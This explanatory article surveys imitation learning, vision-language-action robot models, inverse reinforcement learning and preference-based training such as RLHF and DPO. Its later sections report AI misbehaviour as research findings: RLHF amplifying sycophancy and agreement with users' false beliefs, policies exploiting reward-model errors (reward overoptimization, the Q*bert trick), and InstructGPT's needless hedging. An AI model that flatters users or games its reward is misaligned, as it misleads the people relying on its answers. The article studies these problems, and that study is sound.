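A delayed policy acts on an old image but still decides at every step, and on the Libero suites it did about as well as chunking or better. A common explanation for chunking, that a policy deciding once every ten steps has a tenth as many chances to go wrong, doesn't account for this result. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the old image helps because the robot had strayed less when it was taken. In their worst case, a single-step policy can multiply its error by about 2^T over T steps, and a policy with a chunk or delay of k steps by at most about (k + 1)^(T/k). For T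 = 20 and k = 5, those factors are roughly a million and 1,300. The old image also helps with the drawer, since an image from before the pause shows how long ago the gripper arrived.

On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay wasn't enough to match the performance of chunking, but picking a delay at random at each step came much closer. This suggests that a chunked policy works partly like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel.

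Compounding error may therefore have caused less of the trouble than people usually assume. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), adding data or noise to limit compounding error only modestly changed the best number of actions to execute before looking again. Changing whether the expert relied on memory had a larger effect. The exception was the smallest dataset, with 100 demonstrations, where executing four actions at a time worked best even when the expert didn't rely on memory. This fits Chen and colleagues' results, in which clones trained on a single demonstration did very badly.

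### Wrong cues and broken cups

Some failures persist no matter how many demonstrations of the same kind the clone gets. For example, a car that records ten frames a second and waits 30 seconds at a red light might stay still for 299 frames and start moving on the 300th. A policy that always repeats its previous action would be right 99.7 percent of the time, but the car would never leave the light. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists this "inertia problem" among several known forms of *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. Researchers disagree about whether these failures come from causal confusion or the usual shift in states, and each case has so far needed its own fix or costly expert labels, as in DAgger.

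The log loss gives some protection in the traffic light example, because a policy that gives "go" a probability near zero incurs a large loss on the 300th frame. It gives no protection if the misleading cue fits every demonstration. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to go with horizontal pulls. When tested in front of a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. It succeeded in only 44 percent of trials. Rebalancing the dataset after a search for the demonstrations responsible raised the success rate to 84 percent.

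An explicit reward would not necessarily have helped. An IRL algorithm given the same recordings could infer a reward based on the background, just as it could attribute a decision to a patient's age when it depended on blood pressure. In both cases the remedy is data in which the cue and the cause do not always vary together.

DAgger and recovery demonstrations help when the expert can show how to correct a mistake, but some mistakes, such as breaking a cup, can't be corrected. The log-loss guarantee still holds for these, since it already assumes that a departure from the expert's actions may ruin the whole episode, though the 1.8 percent failure rate it allows would be acceptable for sorting blocks but not for surgery. By the same formula, reducing that rate to one episode in a million would take about 18 million demonstrations. A learner with a good simulator can harmlessly make as many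 of these mistakes as it needs to.

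## How did large sequence models take over robot learning and driving?

The first version of ALVINN, Carnegie Mellon's 1988 driving network, learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than from a human driver. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau explains that collecting enough real pictures looked too difficult. The network steered a van along a 400-meter path through woods at half a meter per second. Pomerleau already saw a problem with learning from a person, because a good driver stays in the middle of the road and the recordings never show how to get back there after a mistake.

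He describes his solution in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. While a person drove, software shifted each camera image sideways by up to 1.75 meters in either direction and corrected the recorded steering to match, which turned one image into 15 examples. The shifted images taught the network to steer back after drifting, without a reward or a simulator. A smaller version of the network learned a road this way from about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's limit, including on stretches it had never seen.

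Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at the self-driving company Waymo, found in *ChauffeurNet* that plain behavior cloning could not handle complex driving, even with 30 million examples. So they altered the recorded driving to create collisions and trips off the road, and added penalties for both to the training loss.

### Control as a sequence

Large language models made the transformer, a network trained to predict the next element of a sequence, the obvious thing to try on robots. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues published in 2021, rewrites each recording as

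R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R at each step is the total reward from there to the end of the recording. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use it, an engineer asks for a high total. If the target is 10 and the agent earns 3, the target for the next step becomes 7. This is supervised learning throughout, yet the agent can do better than the average recording, because the network has learned how high-scoring and low-scoring play differ. The method needs recorded rewards, though, and it can't tell a high total earned by skill from one earned by luck.

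*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites this work as a direct inspiration for Google's robot model, but the model uses a written instruction in place of the return. Every episode in its training data was a success, so the return would have been the same each time.

RT-1 takes the instruction and the six latest camera images, and outputs 11 values: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that chooses between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. It picks each value from up to 256 bins, much as a language model picks a word, and trains with the same log loss. Bins also let the model match the expert exactly, since commands of 0.500 and 0.501 will usually fall in the same bin.

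Over 17 months, 13 robots recorded about 130,000 demonstrations of more than 700 instructions. RT-1, which was trained on this data, succeeded on 97 percent of the instructions it had seen in training and beat the next best method by 25 percent on new ones.

### More than one right answer

When ALVINN reached a fork in the road, its output often swung back and forth between the two branches. The same problem arises whenever more than one action is correct. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset steer left around a tree (−1) and half steer right (+1). A policy trained to minimize squared error will output the average, 0, and drive straight into the tree.

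Diffusion Policy, from Cheng Chi and colleagues in 2023, avoids averaging. During training, the network learns to predict the random noise added to a recorded sequence of actions, given the noisy actions and the camera image. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps, ending near −1 or +1 depending on the noise it started from. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that Diffusion Policy improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9 percent, with 90 to 210 demonstrations for each real-world task.

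Tony Zhao and colleagues took a different approach in the same year with ACT, the transformer that introduced action chunking. During training, a second network compresses each recorded chunk of actions into a few numbers that capture the demonstrator's style. The policy learns to reproduce the chunk from those numbers and the camera images, so it doesn't have to average over styles. At run time, the policy uses the same fixed numbers throughout. With 50 demonstrations per task, ACT learned delicate two-handed skills on low-cost arms.

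### Why a supervised loss could use everyone's data

In 2023, Google's RT-2 represented robot actions as text, which allowed a vision-language model with 55 billion parameters to train on robot recordings and questions about web images together. It was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained vision-language model adapted to output robot actions. A few months later, Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration of 21 institutions, put more than a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot into one format.

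The loss makes this kind of mixing easy. A training batch might contain a photograph with a question and answer, and a view of a kitchen counter with the arm movement a person chose. The computer calculates the log loss for each example and adds the results. Data from a new robot only adds terms to the sum, so training doesn't require simulating that robot or still having it.

The inner loop of IRL also requires practice, so 22 kinds of robot require 22 simulators or 22 real machines. Captioned photographs don't provide an environment to practice in. Practice is also slow with a large model. RT-2 produced one to three actions per second. At three per second, one copy of the model would take almost four months to complete the 30 million practice steps that TRIRL used on the simulated Ant.

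Engineers can get around some of these practical obstacles. Many copies of a model can practice in parallel, and some IRL methods learn from recordings alone. Reinforcement learning also works on large robot models now. *PolicyTrim* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three VLAs, using a hand-written bonus for finishing early. If the budget is 200 steps and the robot finishes in 120, the bonus is 80/200, or 0.4. Training cut physical steps by 51.4 percent without reducing success, which indicates how much wasted motion the imitation-trained models contained. But the reward formula stayed fixed during each stage of training, whereas classic IRL would have to keep retraining a model of this size while the reward changed.

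Pooling data also took work for cloning. Robots differ in their joints and cameras, so developers convert actions to shared physical quantities or tell the model which robot each example came from. Ordinary internet video has no action labels, so a model can't clone it directly. Some methods first infer action-like codes from the changes between frames, then train a small network to convert the codes into real commands.

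The evidence for pooling robot data is stronger than the evidence for adding web data. Kadam and Parsa cite tests of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, in which data from other robots and environments mattered most in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

### The position in late 2026

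Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, about five years of full-time work for one person. π0 joins a vision-language model to a second set of weights that generates chunks of actions by *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion that usually needs fewer steps. It can send up to 50 commands per second. LingBot-VLA, a 2026 model, improved steadily on later tasks as its training data grew from 3,000 to about 20,000 hours.

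Kadam and Parsa describe supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the target robot as the default way to adapt these models, often with about 50 demonstrations per task. Results depend heavily on how the fine-tuning is done. OpenVLA, an open model pretrained on 970,000 episodes, averaged a 76.5 percent success rate on the simulated LIBERO tasks, and a better fine-tuning recipe raised this to 97.1 percent. The new recipe predicted chunks of continuous actions instead of RT-1-style bins, so cloning can succeed without treating actions as words.

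Of the 22 models the survey compares in detail, seven do something distinctive after pretraining. A few use reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts, as π*0.6 does. Other developers have moved away from the standard VLA. *World-action models* still learn from recordings, but they learn to predict future camera images along with actions. In October and November 2026, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, general models that control robot arms by planning the task and writing code. Google has not published how they work.

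### Six algorithms on the same recordings

We need experiments that give rival methods the same data to establish whether cloning was the better algorithm, because the growth of these models doesn't show that. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods on the Robomimic benchmark. Some were forms of cloning, and others used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and rewards without further trial and error. The only reward was 1 for completing the task.

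The table gives success rates in percent for four of the methods. BCQ considers only actions similar to those in the data, and CQL lowers its estimates for actions the data do not contain. The machine recordings come from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run.

| Task | Who made the recordings | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Machine | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
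| Move a can | Machine | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Move a can | Six people | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Fit a nut on a peg | Six people | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Pass a hammer between arms | Six people | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Hang a tool | One expert | 29.3 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning method, beat behavioral cloning on machine-generated demonstrations but did much worse than cloning on human ones. Giving the policy a memory of past observations usually helped with human data, which fits the earlier finding that people act on more than the current image.

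Mandlekar and colleagues also built a dataset that paired a successful and a failed human attempt from each starting position. BCQ succeeded 44.7 percent of the time on it, compared with 64.0 percent for plain cloning and 70.0 percent for cloning with memory. A reward may add little when nearly every demonstration succeeds, but half of these demonstrations failed, so that would not explain the gap here, and they leave the cause open.

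None of the six methods used IRL, but an IRL method that inferred a reward and then relied on BCQ or CQL would probably have done no better. Those two algorithms had the correct reward and still could not use it well without practice. They were the algorithms available in 2021, however, and researchers are still trying to improve on them with the same human recordings, as in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

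### Minecraft without a score

The BASALT competitions tested a wider range of methods on tasks whose reward functions are hard to write. Teams built Minecraft agents to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen animals and build a village house. The organizers supplied human demonstrations but no reward function, and human judges compared videos of the agents in pairs. Scores are relative to the other entries in the same year.

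The cloned agent that the organizers provided in 2021 walked up to waterfalls but rarely made one. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) suggests this is probably because placing water is a tiny fraction of the recorded actions, so a policy that almost never does it still predicts people's actions well.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The winning team, KAIROS, used behavioral cloning only for navigation. It trained a classifier on about 82,000 hand-labeled images to recognize the surroundings, and wrote scripts for what the agent could not learn from data. The second team used IQ-Learn, the IRL method that needs no nested loop, and gave its network a memory. The third team trained a reward model on comparisons between clips, using fixed rules, such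 as preferring human clips to the agent's, instead of human judgment to decide each comparison. The reward model predicted more than 80 percent of the comparisons correctly but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version trained by imitation.

The three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the cloning baseline scored −0.21. Shah and colleagues say that a second round of judging could have changed the order of the top three. KAIROS led because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. Over the other three tasks, IQ-Learn had the highest average, at 0.74, and KAIROS averaged −0.05. IRL therefore did well in this contest when it avoided the inner loop.

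In 2022, every team could start from VPT, a model that OpenAI had pretrained on online videos of people playing Minecraft. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning entry again used scripts, combined with image detectors and a cloned VPT model that moved the agent around. It scored 0.73. The second-place team searched the demonstrations for the situation most like the current one and copied what the person did next, which scored 0.13. The third-place team improved the cloning baseline by giving rare actions more weight and scored 0.06.

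KAIROS returned with an entry that combined IQ-Learn with a reward learned from human comparisons. It scored −0.36, slightly below the cloning baseline at −0.32, and another team's preference-based reward model scored −0.38. These gaps are small. The rules also favored simple methods, because the organizers retrained each finalist for at most four days on one older graphics card, with up to ten hours of human feedback. Two expert human players scored 2.17 and 2.43, so every learned agent was far from solving the tasks. Cloning plus hand-written code was the most effective combination for a small team with a deadline, but this is weak evidence about how the other methods would perform with more computation.

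### A hand-written reward for driving

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, ran a larger comparison at Waymo, using over 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. They trained a policy, BC-SAC, to maximize

expected total reward + λ · E[log π(a|s)]

where the last term is the cloning objective, averaged over the recordings, and λ sets its weight. The reward contains two penalties. One starts when the car comes within a meter of another vehicle, so a gap of 0.4 meters costs 0.6. The other does the same for the edge of the road.

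Abbeel and Ng had turned to IRL because they couldn't write down everything a driver weighs. Lu and colleagues didn't have to, because their policy learned ordinary driving from demonstrations and the reward they wrote only had to cover safety.

They ranked scenes by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them, then trained every method on the hardest tenth. The failure rates below are the percentages of ten-second scenes in which the car hit something or left the road. Progress is the distance the car covered along the route, as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance.

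| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The 38 percent reduction in failures highlighted in the study is relative to adversarial imitation, a drop from 4.21 to 2.59. Compared with cloning, the reduction is 55 percent. BC-SAC also covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from slower driving, but adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety.

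The comparison between cloning and adversarial imitation matters more for IRL, because adversarial imitation is closely related to IRL. On a large set of real human data, adversarial imitation had fewer failures than cloning in all 12 combinations of training and test scenes, and its failure rate across all scenes was slightly below BC-SAC's. Unlike most robot laboratories, Waymo had a fast simulator in which a simple model of a car's motion is good enough to practice with.

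That simulator also limits the result. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake for a car that behaved differently from the original driver. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 were collisions of this kind. The team tested the policies only in simulation, and a study from 2022 can't settle how today's driving systems compare. (Some driving planners do use IRL.)

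### When the objects move

Critics point out that VLAs with high benchmark scores can still be brittle. Kadam and Parsa cite two sets of tests that alter the LIBERO scenes. In LIBERO-PRO, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90 percent to zero when objects were placed slightly away from their training positions, while π0.5 still succeeded 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks. In LIBERO-Plus, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95 percent to under 30, and the instruction had little effect on what many models did.

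The criticism is right about the benchmark, because a model that scores 97 percent may have learned movements tied to particular positions. Cloning doesn't penalize this when the training scenes barely vary, and it doesn't train a model to use the instruction if the picture alone identifies the task.

The criticism is harder to apply to every cloned policy. LIBERO uses fixed scenes, whereas π0.5 trained on data from about 100 homes and could then clean homes it had never seen. This suggests that variety in the data matters a great deal, as it did for rewards transferred between environments. Learning a reward would not automatically fix the problem, since AIRL's learned reward also failed in situations unlike its demonstrations.

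### Was it the data or the algorithm?

Another objection is that data and large models explain the success, and that cloning happened to be the method in use when they arrived. New VLAs usually change the architecture, the data and the training schedule together, which makes it hard to say what caused an improvement. SimVLA, a 2026 model with half a billion parameters, matched far larger ones by using a standardized training recipe. The SimVLA paper argues that many reported gains are hard to separate from differences in recipe.

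Size alone is therefore a weak explanation. ACT's results with 50 demonstrations also show that cloning can teach a robot a single task without a huge dataset. The objection is more convincing for robots that handle many tasks in unfamiliar places, because the gains there came with larger and more varied collections of recordings. In RT-1's own tests, the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

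But the choice of algorithm affected how much data developers could use. Cloning could learn from a million trajectories on 22 kinds of robot because it needed only the recordings. The Waymo results suggest that a method that practices in a good simulator can outperform cloning on the same data. Most robots had no such simulator, so developers used the extra data for cloning.

Learned simulators may change this. Genie Envisioner, one of the systems in Kadam and Parsa's survey, includes a video model that generates what a robot would see after each action, so a policy can be trained or tested in a generated world. Its developers have not yet checked those tests against results on real robots.

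## Why did comparisons displace demonstrations as the source of learned rewards?

Robot developers mostly stopped learning rewards, but language model developers kept learning them, using people's comparisons instead of an expert's actions. They show people two outputs, ask which is better, and train a network called the *reward model* to predict the choices. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to score well on the reward model. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

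Comparisons are easier for people to give than demonstrations. Leike, Krueger and colleagues base their approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* on the assumption that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Someone who can't control a robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip can still recognize a good one. A demonstrator also has to know which early moves lead to a good result later, while a judge can let reinforcement learning find those moves. The assumption is weaker for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can take as much knowledge as giving it.

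### Two options instead of every path

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model of such choices in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose one summary has a reward of 2.00 and another has 0.61. The difference is 1.39, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose the first summary 80 percent of the time. The toll-road driver example had the same numbers because, with only two options, Bradley-Terry and maximum-entropy IRL use the same formula.

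In maximum-entropy IRL, the sum Z covers every path the expert could have taken, but for a comparison between two summaries it has only two terms, one for each summary.

Fitting the reward model is therefore ordinary classification. The network scores both options, and the loss is −log of the probability the network assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.22 if the person picks the first summary and 1.61 if they pick the second. Each update raises the chosen option's score relative to the other's, and no step involves planning or a simulator.

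As with the two roads, the rewards have no zero point, but this is harmless as long as the policy chooses only its answer to a given question.

The model also assumes that people agree on easy comparisons and split on close ones, but real people sometimes make mistakes on easy ones too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allowed for this by assuming that 10 percent of answers are random, so the predicted probability that a person picks the better option never goes above 95 percent, however large the difference in reward.

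### Learning from bad demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, by Daniel Brown and colleagues, introduced T-REX, a method that combines elements of IRL and preference learning. Like IRL, T-REX starts from demonstrations, but somebody ranks them from worst to best. A network then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a reward function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward, and a single run of reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward.

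Classic IRL learns a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, while T-REX learns one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. T-REX's reward can therefore favor behavior better than any demonstration. For example, if a game in which the player breaks 30 bricks ranks above one with 20, and that ranks above one with 10, a reward that counts bricks fits the ranking and would favor a game with 200. A reward of zero for everything fits any demonstration in classic IRL, but it doesn't fit a ranking because it predicts that either game in a pair is equally likely to rank higher.

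Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 recordings per game taken at successive stages of another agent's training. The table shows scores for five of the games. T-REX and the cloning method did not receive the recorded actions, but GAIL did.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
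| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, all except Hero. The largest gain was in Q*bert, but it is weak evidence for the learned reward, because the reward tracked the true score poorly there. The policy had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations showed.

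These rankings also came from the true scores. When crowd workers ranked the recordings instead, they got only 63 to 88 percent of pairs right, depending on the game, and T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five games. That is still a strong result for such noisy data, since adversarial imitation had done badly on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations.

The table below sets the procedures side by side.

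| | Classic IRL | T-REX | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Good demonstrations | A ranking of demonstrations, good or bad | Choices between pairs of the policy's outputs |
| Assumption about people | They act almost optimally, and costly mistakes are rare | They usually rank correctly | They usually choose correctly, with more errors on close pairs |
| Policy training | After every change to the reward | Once | Once per batch of comparisons, or continuously |
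| Better than the demonstrator? | Rarely | Yes, if the reward extrapolates | Yes, if people can recognize better behavior |

### Nine hundred choices for a backflip

Christiano and colleagues had already shown that people could train an agent without any demonstrations. As the agent trained, software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior and sent them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called it a tie or skipped the pair, usually within five seconds. The reward network trained on all the answers so far, and the policy trained on the latest reward.

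On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the real score, because people gave credit for progress toward passing a car, while the score only counts completed passes. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences mean little.

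The team also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time.

When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the task from the early clips. RLHF therefore needs to alternate between updating the reward model and the policy, much like IRL, but a new comparison can improve the reward model at any point, without waiting for an inner loop to finish.

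### From summaries to InstructGPT

Language models already had plenty of demonstrations in the enormous amount of text people have written. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) explains why imitating that text was not enough. The log loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it trains the model to reproduce bad summaries along with good ones.

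A team at OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used it to improve a model that had first learned from human-written summaries. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only from demonstrations, the figure was 43 percent. RLHF had therefore produced a policy whose summaries people judged better than those of its demonstrators, although the demonstrators were ordinary Reddit users summarizing their own posts.

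Some of the gain came from longer summaries. For the team's 6.7-billion-parameter model, adjusting for length lowered the preference rate by about five points, to 65 percent. The test against demonstrations was also unequal, because labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons and the team could not afford to test what the same effort would have achieved if spent on writing high-quality summaries.

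Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests. The result was InstructGPT, which they trained in three stages with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and a pretrained GPT-3 model learned to imitate them. This supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs for the reward model to learn from.
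3. The fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) raised its scores from the reward model. A penalty kept it close to the model from the first stage.

Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But GPT-3 had no training on instructions, so this result doesn't separate the effect of comparisons from that of demonstrations. A better test compares InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time, though it also had the benefit of more human data.

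For the largest model, reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2 percent as much as pretraining GPT-3. Reinforcement learning was also practical for language models, unlike for most robots, because a language model can practice just by writing an answer and receiving a score, without needing a simulator or risking breaking anything.

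### Removing the reward model

RLHF still required training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on a large network, which can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual RLHF objective for a prompt x and an answer y:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π has moved away from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has a known form,

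π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean adding up all possible answers, so the formula is of little direct use. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel:

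P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)])

The language model can compute every quantity on the right. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the difference is 2 ln 2, or 1.39, and the model predicts that people prefer A 80 percent of the time. DPO adjusts the policy until predictions like this match the recorded choices.

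Direct preference optimization removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the need to generate new answers during training. It uses only the policy and a frozen copy of the original model. The reward is still implicit in the mathematics and can be calculated from the two models' probabilities.

On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 as a judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written version 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58 percent of direct comparisons. The largest model in these tests had only 6 billion parameters. (Whether an explicit reward is still worth learning depends on later and larger comparisons.)

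Rafailov and colleagues also ran a partial version of the baseline that Stiennon and colleagues lacked, using the winning answer from each pair as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. This did not significantly improve on the starting model, so much of the useful information was in the contrast between the two answers. However, a language model had written most of the winning answers, and fine-tuning on excellent human-written summaries might have helped more.

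### Inconsistent raters and shared biases

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, this would mean each labeler picked the more popular answer about 84 percent of the time.

Random errors do limited damage because they average out over many comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added simulated noise that flipped about a third of the labels in a set of 300,000 comparisons. The policy's true reward still grew with the amount of data much as it did without the added noise.

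But some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as noise. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a short answer and 40 percent prefer a detailed one. The short answer gets a reward 0.41 higher, and a policy that only maximizes reward gives everyone the short answer. More data would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise, but the policy would still give everyone the short answer.

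By the same arithmetic, optimization can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30 percent of its answers, and raters prefer agreeable answers to otherwise equal ones 60 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, so the policy agrees 96 percent of the time. With β at 1, it agrees 39 percent of the time.

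*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general version, in which training increases agreement with the user's stance if agreeable answers are already overrepresented among the model's high-reward answers. The researchers measured this imbalance before training for several models and datasets, and it predicted the direction in which behavior changed.

Raters' preferences seem to create a real but uneven pressure toward flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons and found that, other things being equal, people somewhat favored answers that matched the user's beliefs, but also favored truthful ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at three datasets and found that the preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, although ties were common and the largest differences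 often occurred where the user was right.

Length has a clearer effect on learned rewards. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the learned reward with one that measured only length, and this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised models. That result casts doubt on whether the reward models in those tests had learned much about quality. Still, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, people often do want more detail, so a reward that ignores length entirely might also be wrong.

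InstructGPT also learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they instructed labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

### When higher scores mean worse answers

A reward model only approximates what people prefer, and a policy that optimizes it hard enough will exploit its errors, a problem called *reward overoptimization*. Measuring this with people would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized policies against the smaller models. They could then score every policy with the gold model.

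One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

R = d(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gold reward would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, choosing among more answers would make the result worse, even though the small model's score kept rising. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with b·log d in place of b·d.

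Part of the explanation is that when scores contain errors, the highest-scoring output tends to be both good and overrated. But if the errors were only well-behaved random noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the score and never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors are less well-behaved than that or something else is also going wrong.

Larger reward models and more data both allowed more optimization before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. The KL penalty, which is meant to prevent overoptimization, had about the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the settings.

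Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human labelers instead of a gold model. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until a higher score predicted that people would like a summary less.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues showed that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They tested the data part of this formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labelers. Over that range, √log M rises only from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data buys an increase of about 40 percent. The formula also gives a practical rule, which is to let the policy move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows.

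DPO drops the reward model but still suffers from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods.

### Demonstrations came back as a starting point

Comparisons can only select among behaviors that the policy already produces. If an agent never reaches the first key in a maze, comparing clips of its behavior can't teach it what to do with the key. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) therefore trained agents by imitation first and then improved them with a reward model. This worked on games that need a lot of exploration, including Hero, where T-REX scored zero. InstructGPT's first stage serves the same purpose.

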